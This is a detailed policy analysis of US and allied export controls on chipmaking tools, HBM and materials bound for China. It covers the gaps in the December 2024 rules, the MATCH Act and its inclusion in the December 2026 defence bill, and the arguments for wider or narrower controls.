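The December 2024 package contains two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools. The tool rule covers machines on the country-wide list when the seller knows they are going to China, Macau or another D:5 country. The facility rule covers a much longer list of machines and parts, but only for organisations that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the package, counts 16 such organisations. They include SMIC subsidiaries, fabs linked to Huawei, and XMC, a subsidiary of the NAND maker YMTC that was developing HBM.

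A single chip can trigger either rule. Suppose a South Korean company builds a deposition machine that contains a controller chip from TSMC. TSMC uses American equipment, so the chip counts as a product of American technology, and the machine becomes subject to US regulations. If the machine is on the country-wide list, the company needs a US licence to sell it to China. BIS treats any chip in a listed tool as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping.

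A Japanese company could ship the same machine from Japan without a US licence. BIS exempts tool exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, as long as the seller has no Chinese parent. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among them, although CSIS considers all five important to the tool industry. These five can become exempt from the tool rule if they control the same items as the United States and review applications under the same policy.

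The 33 countries do not have to meet that condition. BIS justified their exemption partly by saying that they have the authority to control the most important tools, but they have not necessarily used it. Germany, for example, had resisted matching the US controls when Rhodium Group reviewed the package. BIS could remove a country from the list, but until then its exporters are subject mainly to their own government's controls.

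The exemption depends on the country the tool ships from. ASML does not need a US licence under the tool rule to ship from the Netherlands, but it could need one to ship from Malaysia. The rule also affects American toolmakers, some of which had been supplying Chinese fabs through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

### Lithography

EUV machines are the most tightly controlled tools, and both the United States and the Netherlands require a licence to export them. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had in 2018 licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, but the licence lapsed after American pressure and ASML never shipped the machine. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that an EUV machine could be operating in China, which ASML denied.

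Without EUV, SMIC relies on immersion DUV machines, which project the pattern through a thin layer of water. To make finer features, it prints a single layer of a chip in several passes, a method called multipatterning. The passes have to line up closely, so the accuracy of this alignment, called overlay, largely determines how useful a machine is for advanced chips.

BIS divides immersion lithography machines into two groups by overlay. Machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less need a licence for export to anywhere in China. According to CSIS, this group covers ASML's NXT:2000i and any machine that performs as well. Machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, such as the older NXT:1980i, are in the general-purpose group, so US restrictions apply mainly to named facilities and advanced fabs.

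The Dutch government has required a licence for the NXT:2000i and later models since 2023, and for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024. It can still approve sales of the two older models, and AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell older immersion machines to China. For AI chips, this may be the most important gap in the controls, because these machines can print both processors and the DRAM dies in HBM.

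BIS applies a similar division to nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. Machines with an overlay below 1.5 nanometres need a licence for all of China, and those between 1.5 and 4 nanometres need one mainly for named facilities. The technology is unproven for advanced production, but chipmakers could use it to get around the limits on DUV.

### Etching, deposition and measurement

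The December 2024 package loosened some controls and added others. BIS moved seven kinds of tool from the country-wide list to the general-purpose one because older fabs also use them. These include older immersion machines and some tools for etching, deposition and cleaning. BIS also added many other general-purpose tools, partly to make multipatterning harder. One example is equipment that measures a wafer's shape so that a lithography machine can correct its alignment.

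How a DRAM tool is controlled depends heavily on which list it is on. A DRAM cell stores its charge in a capacitor, which manufacturers build inside a deep, narrow hole. As cells shrink, the holes become narrower relative to their depth. BIS's general-purpose list includes etching machines that can make holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide.

BIS also controls machines that coat such holes with an insulator. Machines that can coat holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide, a ratio BIS associates with advanced DRAM, are on the general-purpose list. The country-wide control starts at a ratio of 200, which is typical of 3D DRAM, a future design that stacks memory cells vertically. Chinese buyers can therefore get many of the tools for making today's advanced DRAM unless the fab or company is restricted.

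Measurement tools are mostly in the general-purpose group too. BIS controls machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, and machines that use light to measure the three-dimensional shape of a circuit. The Netherlands added some measurement and inspection equipment to its own list in April 2025.

Japan's 2023 list included 11 kinds of deposition tool and three kinds of etching tool. If a Japanese machine is not on the list, its maker can often sell it even to a Footnote 5 facility, because the facility rule does not apply to Japanese companies shipping from Japan. US regulations could still cover the machine if it exceeds the normal 25% limit on controlled American content.

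### Tools for HBM and packaging

The through-silicon vias in an HBM stack begin as deep holes in each die. BIS put two kinds of etching machine used to make these vias on the country-wide list. One etches holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. The other removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the vias. The thresholds are meant to exclude equipment for less advanced packaging.

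Equipment for joining the dies is less restricted. Manufacturers use heat and pressure to bond HBM dies through tiny metal bumps, a process called thermocompression bonding. Hybrid bonding joins the dies directly, which makes the stack thinner and will probably matter for later generations. AI Frontiers found that the 2024 controls did not target hybrid bonding equipment, and it also suggested controls on plasma dicing machines, which separate dies from a wafer. *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would cover equipment for both kinds of bonding.

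A Chinese company that buys bonding machines still needs good DRAM dies and a way to make the vias. The lack of a control on bonding machines therefore matters more as Chinese memory improves.

### Parts and servicing

BIS controls parts for Chinese toolmakers through an end-use rule. Any item subject to US regulations and on the Commerce Control List needs a licence if it will help a Chinese company develop or produce listed chipmaking tools. This includes parts that another company first builds into a larger component abroad. The rule doesn't cover simple parts that are not on the Commerce Control List, but they may still need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List. BIS added nearly every major Chinese toolmaker to the Entity List in December 2024, including Naura, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning equipment.

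These restrictions are weaker for parts from allied countries. An ordinary Entity List entry covers only goods subject to US regulations, so a German or Japanese supplier can often sell parts with little American content to a Chinese toolmaker. Rhodium Group expected that the December 2024 listings would do little to constrain Chinese toolmakers, which had spent years stockpiling parts and reducing their dependence on American suppliers.

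A temporary general licence allows American and allied companies to have some less sensitive parts for their own tools made in China. The December 2024 rule set the licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

Machines already in China need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment. US rules restrict the work Americans can do for advanced Chinese fabs and the American parts they can supply, but BIS has no equivalent rule for foreign engineers. It does warn suppliers to investigate before servicing a machine that may have reached China without a licence or that a third party has altered for more advanced work.

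The Netherlands has not imposed a general ban on servicing ASML's machines in China. Controls on new sales alone leave the existing machines running, and AI Frontiers was still calling for a servicing ban in February 2026 because it would make those machines less useful over time.

### Design software

BIS restricts design software according to what it does and what the customer will make with it. Software for advanced packages that combine several chips needs a licence for any destination in China. General-purpose controls cover software for multipatterning and for computational lithography, which adjusts a circuit pattern to allow for distortions in printing.

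Sellers of other design software covered by US regulations need a licence if they know the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China or another D:5 country. A Chinese designer can usually buy the same software to design less advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration required Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens to get licences for a much wider range of sales to Chinese customers, but it lifted the requirement in July during trade negotiations.

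Customers often need new software keys to keep using a program. BIS treats a key the same way as the software it unlocks. If BIS adds a company to the Entity List, the software supplier needs a licence to renew the company's key, even if the company bought the software legally.

### Photoresist, gases and other materials

Few materials have strict controls of their own. The Commerce Control List restricts photoresist for EUV. It controls ordinary photoresist for the 193-nanometre light used in immersion DUV only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exports to China do not normally need a licence. One entry on the list covers very pure arsine and phosphine, gases used to add small amounts of arsenic or phosphorus to silicon, but not most etching gases.

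A material without strict controls of its own can still need a licence if it is going to an advanced fab. This gives BIS considerable control over American chemicals but much less over Japanese ones, because neither of the December 2024 foreign direct product rules covers materials. Japanese companies, which dominate the world market for immersion DUV photoresist, can therefore usually sell it to SMIC without a US licence.

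### Fabs that make advanced chips

BIS (2022) introduced the end-use rule for advanced fabs in October 2022. A seller needs a licence for any item subject to US regulations, including ordinary pumps and chemicals, if it knows the item will help make chips at a facility in China that produces advanced ones. A seller that cannot tell whether the facility makes advanced chips still needs a licence for listed tools, materials, software and technology.

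The rule covers logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, logic chips with non-planar transistors, and NAND with at least 128 layers. For DRAM, it originally used a production process of 18 nanometres or less. BIS found that fabs could greatly increase memory density without crossing that line, and that the test did not capture HBM. In December 2024 it substituted limits based on cell size and density, which BIS (2025) revised a month later. DRAM now counts as advanced if it meets any of three tests:

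- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres
- a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die

A facility normally means one building, which gave companies a reason to put old and advanced production in adjacent buildings. Some connected the buildings with a "wafer bridge" so they could use tools sold for the older fab to make advanced chips. Since December 2024, sellers have had to treat connected buildings as one facility unless they can show that the customer's building does not make advanced chips.

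The end-use rule is hard to apply. SemiAnalysis analysts, quoted by CSIS, argued that most tools for 7-nanometre chips can plausibly go to a 28-nanometre line. The seller may have little beyond the customer's word to establish how a tool will be used. BIS names individual companies partly to reduce this uncertainty.

### SMIC, YMTC and CXMT

SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020 and YMTC since 2022. Goods subject to US regulations need a licence to be sent to either company, whether or not they are for advanced chips. The facility rule extends the licence requirement to foreign-made tools for several SMIC subsidiaries and for YMTC's subsidiary XMC. Rhodium Group does not name YMTC itself among the 16 organisations the rule covers.

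One listed facility can receive some older equipment under the Restricted Fabrication Facility exception. The exception does not cover tools on the main lists of advanced and general-purpose equipment. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm each year that the facility is not using the equipment for advanced chips.

CXMT is the Chinese company best placed to make HBM, so its absence from the Entity List matters. AI Frontiers attributes its omission in 2024 largely to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which it says earns 45% of its revenue in China. BIS was reportedly considering adding CXMT in May 2025, but seems to have shelved the idea during trade talks with Beijing.

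CXMT still needs licences for tools on the country-wide list, and the end-use rule applies to any building where it makes advanced DRAM. An Entity List entry would cut off its remaining American supplies, including those for its older production. It would do less to stop Tokyo Electron, because even a Footnote 5 entry would not normally cover tools that a Japanese company ships from Japan. To stop those sales, Japan would have to change its rules or BIS would have to remove that exemption.

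### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which is suspended, would extend the Entity List to any company in which listed firms together own at least half. For example, it would cover a toolmaker owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. The controls on particular items and uses apply to such a company whether or not the rule is in force.

When the one-year suspension ran out in November 2026, BIS extended it by two months. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) links the extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing. BIS has not withdrawn the rule, so it will take effect again on 10 January 2027 unless officials intervene.

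The rule was in force only briefly, but it affected much more than AI hardware. According to CSIS, US pressure related to the rule contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of Nexperia, a maker of older chips whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, is on the Entity List. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages forced Honda to stop production at plants in Mexico.

### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

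In China, Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Both companies had standing authorisations to bring in American equipment until the Commerce Department revoked them in 2025. They now depend on annual licences that limit how much suppliers can ship, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report.

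US officials have allowed equipment that keeps the plants' existing production running, but Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler opposed sending more American tools to upgrade or expand capacity. SK Hynix wanted to fill empty space at Dalian and argued that the revenue would help its subsidiary Solidigm build two NAND plants in New York for about $45 billion. By early December, with no approval for Dalian, Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, according to a Reuters report cited by 권. The two companies had not received their 2027 permits by 9 December.

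Samsung and SK Hynix also need permission from Beijing. CSIS reports that in December 2025 China began requiring fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, and that the two companies received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines.

### The main omissions

The table begins with omissions that affect the manufacture of AI processors or HBM most directly.

| Omission | What remains possible | Connection to AI chips |
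|---|---|---|
| Older immersion DUV machines | Dutch and Japanese sales that their own governments allow | Can print processors and DRAM for HBM |
| Servicing of allied machines | Much of the work by Dutch and Japanese engineers in China | Keeps existing advanced production lines running |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV and many gases | Most sales from Japan, even to listed fabs | Fabs need them to make processors and memory |
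| General-purpose tools for CXMT | Many Japanese sales, and American sales for fabs that make only older chips | Can help CXMT produce DRAM for HBM |
| Hybrid and thermocompression bonding machines | Sales to buyers and for uses that other rules do not restrict | Join DRAM dies into HBM stacks |
| Unlisted subsidiaries | Many purchases until at least 10 January 2027 | Can give listed chipmakers access to tools and parts |
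| Allied parts for Chinese toolmakers | Sales of parts with little controlled American content | Help China build its own tools for future production |
| General design software | Sales for less advanced chips, or for advanced chips made outside D:5 countries and Macau | Helps Chinese companies develop design skills, but does not provide manufacturing capacity |
| Korean memory fabs in China | Equipment for existing production under annual licences | Indirect, because the plants make NAND and ordinary DRAM |

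## The case for controlling more memory and more chipmaking inputs

Advocates of wider controls want to stop China from making its own AI chips in large numbers, and they think the present rules still let it obtain too much of what it needs. The analysts Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula made this argument about memory in AI Frontiers in February 2026. The MATCH Act's sponsors in Congress have made it about chipmaking tools, and in December 2026 negotiators added a version of their proposal to the annual defence bill.

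### The argument

The case rests on four premises:

1. Competitive AI chips need HBM, and three companies make nearly all of it.
2. China cannot yet make HBM of the same quality or in the quantities it needs.
3. A shortage of one input limits the output of every chip that uses it.
4. A control with large gaps achieves little, because buyers use the gaps.

There is strong evidence that HBM is essential and that its production is concentrated. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can run, and the three companies make 97% of HBM. Grunewald and Akula argue that a company that has to use an older generation of HBM makes an inferior product, however fast its processor is.

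China's position is harder to measure. According to Grunewald and Akula, CXMT was making second-generation HBM in early 2026, comparable to what Korean firms first produced in 2016. It was also developing a newer type that would still leave it three or four years behind. Huawei was mostly using HBM it had stockpiled from Samsung. Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese HBM production to fall far short of demand in 2026, though they called their estimates highly uncertain.

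Withholding a million stacks of HBM could prevent Huawei from making about 87,500 working Ascend 910C chips (1,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7). Each chip uses eight stacks, and Grunewald and Akula assume that 7 in 10 packaged chips work.

Their clearest example of a gap is from late 2024 and early 2025. The HBM control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors. Buyers in China could then remove the memory and use it. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged from the companies' return to normal revenues that this trade had stopped, but Chinese firms still have a strong incentive to obtain foreign HBM.

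Some advocates hold that denying China the means to make chips matters more than denying it the chips themselves. Imported chipmaking tools can produce chips for years, while a country that relies on imported chips has to keep buying them from a seller who can stop. On this view, the United States could sell China some chips as long as it withheld HBM and chipmaking tools. The Trump administration allowed sales of the H200 partly in the hope that Chinese customers would choose it over Huawei's chips. Grunewald and Akula argue that this strategy depends on strong HBM controls, which limit how many advanced chips Huawei can offer instead.

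### Whether an input control is tighter than a chip control

An input control reduces production only if that input is the scarcest one. If each chip needs one processor and eight stacks of HBM, and every unit works, then:

chips produced = the smaller of (processors) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose a company has 400,000 processors and 4.8 million memory stacks, enough for 600,000 chips at eight stacks each. Cutting its memory by a quarter, to 3.6 million stacks, doesn't reduce output, because that is still enough for 450,000 chips. Cutting it by half, to 2.4 million, lowers output from 400,000 chips to 300,000. The company could keep up the number of chips by putting fewer or older stacks on each one, but each chip would be slower.

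Memory and tools also differ in how long a sale matters. Huawei can use an HBM stack in only one chip, while a lithography or etching machine adds to output every year until it wears out or lacks parts. The claim that input controls are tighter than chip controls is therefore stronger for tools than for memory.

But tool controls take longer to work because the machines already in China keep running. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis which found that CXMT had probably acquired enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

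Input controls also don't restrict chips made outside China, such as licensed H200s, which arrive with their HBM already installed. Controls on memory and tools can limit China's own chip production while its companies' total computing power still grows. A government concerned mainly with the next year or two would therefore have more reason to restrict finished chips and HBM than to add controls on tools.

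### Proposals for closing the gaps

The most prominent proposal is to put CXMT on the Entity List, which would cut off its remaining American supplies but not Tokyo Electron's shipments from Japan. Grunewald and Akula therefore want Washington to persuade Japan to change its law or to find Tokyo Electron other customers. As a last resort, they would have Washington revoke Japan's exemption from the foreign direct product rules. They also want the packaging companies that support Huawei added to the Entity List.

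A ban on servicing ASML's lithography machines in China would address the equipment that Chinese fabs already own. If diplomacy allowed, Grunewald and Akula would also support stopping sales of the older immersion machines that the Dutch government can still approve.

Controls on hybrid bonding equipment would prepare for later generations of HBM. Grunewald and Akula suggest also controlling plasma dicing machines and tools that measure the alignment between layers. Introducing these controls before Chinese companies need large quantities of the equipment would leave them less time to stockpile it.

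The call for short notice is based on what happened in 2024. US officials signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming, and exporters then had about a month between publication and the compliance date. According to Grunewald and Akula, Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung HBM stacks before the announcement, and Chinese companies acquired 7 million more in the final month. Together these would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. Grunewald and Akula would accept less agreement from allies in order to act faster.

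To prevent the removal of HBM from finished products, they want BIS to warn chipmakers and packagers about orders designed to make the memory easy to detach. They also support the whistleblower rewards proposed in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and a 60% increase in BIS's budget, to $303 million.

None of these proposals would require a licence for ordinary DRAM or NAND. Grunewald and Akula want to close the gaps in controls on HBM and restrict the machines that make it, including those that make its DRAM dies.

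### How the MATCH Act would work

The House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) aims to stop companies in allied countries from selling China tools that American companies cannot. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it on 2 April with cosponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026) on 13 April. Baumgartner then offered a softer replacement, the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated 20 April.

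All three versions follow the same steps. Officials from the Commerce and State Departments list the tools that count as chokepoints and the Chinese facilities that warrant restrictions. They then ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. If a government misses the deadline, the Commerce Department must apply US controls to tools from that country.

Suppose the deadline passed and Japan still allowed a company to sell CXMT a listed deposition machine for advanced DRAM. Commerce could remove Japan's exemption from the foreign direct product rules. If the machine contained a chip that TSMC had made with American equipment, the seller would then need a US licence, which officials would normally refuse. Commerce could lift this control if Japan adopted equivalent rules, but would have to restore it within 60 days of finding that Japan had materially weakened those rules.

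A tool or part counts as a chokepoint if officials determine that no country of concern, such as China, makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The Senate bill is more precise, setting the required volume at 75% of demand from all countries of concern. A Chinese tool is comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside those countries would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's, based on factors such as cost, speed, reliability and precision. If SMIC successfully used a Chinese etching machine that Samsung would not choose, the non-Chinese equivalent would still be a chokepoint.

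Both bills, as introduced, make this comparison as of the date of enactment. The House substitute drops that date, so a later annual review could release some tools from controls once Chinese companies had caught up.

Some tools are on the list regardless of what officials find. The introduced bills cover all immersion DUV machines, tools for making through-silicon vias, and certain other etching and deposition equipment. They also include the general-purpose tools in 3B993 unless officials decide otherwise. The substitute keeps the advanced tools in 3B001 but only one group of lithography machines from 3B993. It drops one of that group's technical limits, apparently the one on overlay, so it would probably still cover the older immersion machines.

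**Parts.** The substitute requires officials to assess several kinds of part:

- electrostatic chucks, which use electric charge to hold a wafer in place
- deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers
- certain radio-frequency generators, which power the plasma used in etching and deposition, and the matching networks that deliver that power

The substitute does not automatically control these parts, but officials who leave one off the list must explain why and certify that the government has no information suggesting that it qualifies. Controls on such parts could narrow the gap for German and Japanese components, because the bills also restrict sales to Chinese toolmakers such as Naura.

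All three versions of the bill cover Chinese-owned plants in China that make advanced chips, which would include an advanced CXMT fab. The introduced bills add all facilities belonging to SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei and the foundry Hua Hong, as well as companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with them. The substitute drops Huawei, Hua Hong and these partners from the list, and its list covers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT only where US rules already restricted them on 1 January 2026. All three versions exempt the plants that Samsung and SK Hynix already run in China, as long as the plants stay foreign-owned.

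The House versions would let the US control any foreign-made item that contains any controlled American content, whereas the usual threshold for China is 25%. A $10 million machine with $1,000 of controlled American parts would qualify. The Senate bill omits the word "controlled", so an ordinary American part would be enough. All three versions also cover items that contain chips made with American technology and items from plants that depend on American equipment. Officials might therefore be able to restrict Japanese photoresist, which the December 2024 foreign direct product rules do not cover.

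The definition of servicing includes remote work, software updates, training and advice as well as repairs. The bills as introduced require officials to deny licences for servicing at covered facilities. The substitute requires a licence but is less explicit about denying it.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review of tools and facilities | Within 60 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
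| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time waiver | Up to 90 more days | Up to 90 more days | Up to 60 more days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Most general-purpose tools | Covered unless officials remove them | Covered unless officials remove them | Covered only if they meet the chokepoint test or already face a near-ban |
| American content needed | Any controlled content | Any content | Any controlled content |
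| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The waiver is available only if an allied government is already taking concrete steps towards equivalent controls. With it, allies could have up to 240 days under the introduced bills and 300 under the substitute. Such a long period conflicts with Grunewald and Akula's call for short notice, because Chinese buyers would know months ahead that they were likely to lose access to equipment such as older immersion DUV machines.

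Officials who use the waiver must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but none of the April versions bans sales in the meantime. Lithography machines take much longer to build than memory, which would limit last-minute buying, though toolmakers could still deliver existing orders.

### The defence bill of December 2026

In June, Baumgartner proposed an amendment adding the MATCH Act to the House's annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment kept the 240-day deadline and required officials to consult allies when deciding which tools to list. By July, lawmakers were moving to include the act along with two bills on AI chips (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep stronger chip controls in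 the final bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and the House released its own draft the same day. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, reports that both drafts use the same language on export controls. The MATCH provisions give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls and require a licence to service equipment at Chinese chip factories. They exempt foreign-owned factories in China and expire after five years.

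The version in the defence bill is therefore a compromise, with the shorter deadline of the introduced bills and the five-year expiry of the House versions. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, called it softer than the original but said it would still require a ban on the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

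As of 9 December, the bill was awaiting a House vote, which could come that week. It would then need to pass the Senate and go to the president. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that, before the bill's text came out, Senator Ruben Gallego had called the MATCH Act too broad and suggested that it might be delayed until 2027. The act's inclusion in the bill made a delay less likely, although the Dutch government was still lobbying against the act.

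Two other export control bills are in the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similarly powerful chips for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require evidence, such as audits or location checks, that smugglers had not diverted chips sold abroad.

Support for all three bills grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about the diversion of chips to China. That controversy was about finished chips, so it helped the MATCH Act politically but provided little evidence about whether tool controls work.

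### Who would gain commercially

Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix would face less competition if CXMT could buy fewer machines. CXMT competes with them in ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, so they would benefit well beyond the market for AI chips. Micron reportedly supports the MATCH Act. Nvidia would also gain if Huawei could make fewer chips, but the AI Overwatch Act would reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

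These interests are a reason to check companies' claims about Chinese competition, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. Commercial interests also influence the other side, as in the Japanese lobbying over CXMT.

American toolmakers could both lose and gain from the MATCH Act. Applied Materials and Lam Research could lose more Chinese sales, but Tokyo Electron and other allied rivals would find it harder to take business that US rules already deny to American companies. The House substitute protects American companies against these rivals. It prohibits officials from using the waiver in a way that would harm the companies' technological lead, and it does not require US controls that allies fail to match in practice.

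## The case for controlling fewer things

People who favour narrower controls disagree about which ones to drop. Some would keep strict limits on finished AI chips and large data centres but leave general-purpose tools and materials alone. Defenders of H200 sales want to sell China good American chips to keep its companies dependent on them and take customers from Huawei. Critics of economic decoupling and parts of the chip industry argue more broadly that each new control does more harm to the United States and its allies than to China.

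These positions can conflict. Selling H200s loosens the limits on finished chips, and someone could support the sales and still want tighter controls on memory and tools.

### Finished chips and large data centres

AI chips are easier to control than most of the goods that go into making them. Each model has a known computing speed, and a buyer who wants thousands of chips is almost certainly building a data centre, so officials have relatively few places to watch. Sellers often cannot tell whether a vacuum pump or a shipment of photoresist will help make AI chips or chips for cars, so controls on such goods disrupt a lot of ordinary trade for each AI chip they keep from being made.

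Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe a working group on chip controls at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its members generally thought the government could attach conditions to chips bound for foreign data centres, such as approved locations, screened users and audits. Some expected a well-chosen threshold for computing power to affect few customers, because ordinary research and business tasks need far less of it than training a frontier model. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is in, although it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips.

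Customers could evade a threshold by splitting their work. Several members noted that if a customer could spread a sensitive task across about ten clusters, officials might have to set the threshold ten times lower. A tenth of the limit in the November 2026 rule would be about 76 H200s, which fit in ten servers. Many universities and start-ups would exceed that lower threshold, and cloud companies would have to collect much more information about lawful customers.

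Chipmakers have also resisted some forms of monitoring. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed requiring new security mechanisms on chips, which he considered untested and potentially infeasible.

Advocates of wider controls reply that even a perfect limit on imported chips would not restrict the chips Huawei designs and SMIC makes. They can also point to leaks in the existing chip controls. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. The article doesn't describe those signs, so it is weak evidence. If the claim is right, it supports closer monitoring of foreign data centres at least as much as new controls on tools.

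The reasons for concentrating on finished chips also apply to HBM and EUV lithography machines, which come from very few suppliers and are easy to identify. The argument for controlling fewer things is therefore much stronger against controls on photoresist or general-purpose etching machines than against the existing controls on HBM and EUV machines.

### Selling H200s to keep Chinese buyers dependent

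The case for selling H200s rests on how hard it is to switch away from Nvidia. Developers who use Nvidia chips write and tune their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that work to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Huawei also needs customers for revenue and to find faults in its hardware and software. If Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, it gives Huawei a protected home market.

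Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reports. CSIS similarly argues that a country that sells products others cannot do without can threaten to withhold them, and that it loses this leverage as it sells less.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s under the January 2026 policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own fabs would make that year. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

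Beijing then held up most of the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

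China had reportedly approved some imports on condition that buyers also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio described as 70:30. Under such a rule, an H200 sale can bring Huawei customers instead of taking them away. Tang and Tran concluded in February that the policy did not seem to be changing China's drive to build its own chips. They expected H200s to fill the gap temporarily while Chinese production grew.

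Defenders of the sales could reply that the policy never had a proper test, because most of the chips did not reach their buyers. Beijing's refusal even suggests that Chinese officials take the risk of dependence seriously. But it also shows the strategy's main weakness, which is that it works only if China's government lets its companies become dependent.

Selling H200s to China also gives it the memory bandwidth that HBM controls withhold. According to Grunewald and Akula, a million H200s would bring China six million HBM stacks, as many as Huawei and Baidu stockpiled from Samsung before the December 2024 controls. Those stacks would ease China's shortage of fast memory, which matters most for running large models for many users.

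The chips in Hong Kong contain about 3.6 million of these stacks. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the chips have presumably already cleared US controls. Beijing could release them without Nvidia shipping any more.

Supporters of the sales can answer in part that Huawei cannot use the memory in an H200 unless someone removes it intact, so the sale gives computing power to companies such as Alibaba without helping Huawei make more chips. Selling H200s while withholding HBM is consistent if the aim is to hold back China's chipmakers, but makes much less sense if it is to limit the total computing power available to Chinese AI companies. Tang and Tran found that the US government had not settled whether its policy was meant to cap China's capabilities, slow their growth or influence how they develop.

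### The foreign-availability test

A control achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable product from someone else, and the American seller still loses the business. US export regulations include a formal test for this, called foreign availability. The test is met if the target country can actually obtain items of comparable quality from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

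A product that is easy to replace when only American companies stop selling it may be very hard to replace when Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies stop too. US officials can sometimes restrict those companies' sales through the foreign direct product rule, even if their governments do not cooperate.

**DDR5 memory.** DDR5 is the ordinary DRAM in recent servers and personal computers. If BIS stopped Micron from selling it to China, Samsung and SK Hynix could take over most of the business. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimates who would gain if American chipmakers lost all their sales to China. It divides the lost sales among other countries according to their existing market shares, which gives South Korean companies about 80% of the lost memory sales and Chinese companies about 4%. A control on American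 DDR5 alone would clearly fail the test.

If the Korean companies also had to stop selling to China, Chinese buyers would turn to CXMT. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes economic decoupling, describes CXMT as rapidly producing both DDR5 and the older DDR4. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still earn about 90% of the world's DRAM revenue, so CXMT might not be able to make enough at first, and China might run short of memory for ordinary computers. But a joint control would do little to limit AI chips, which need HBM, and it would give CXMT a captive market.

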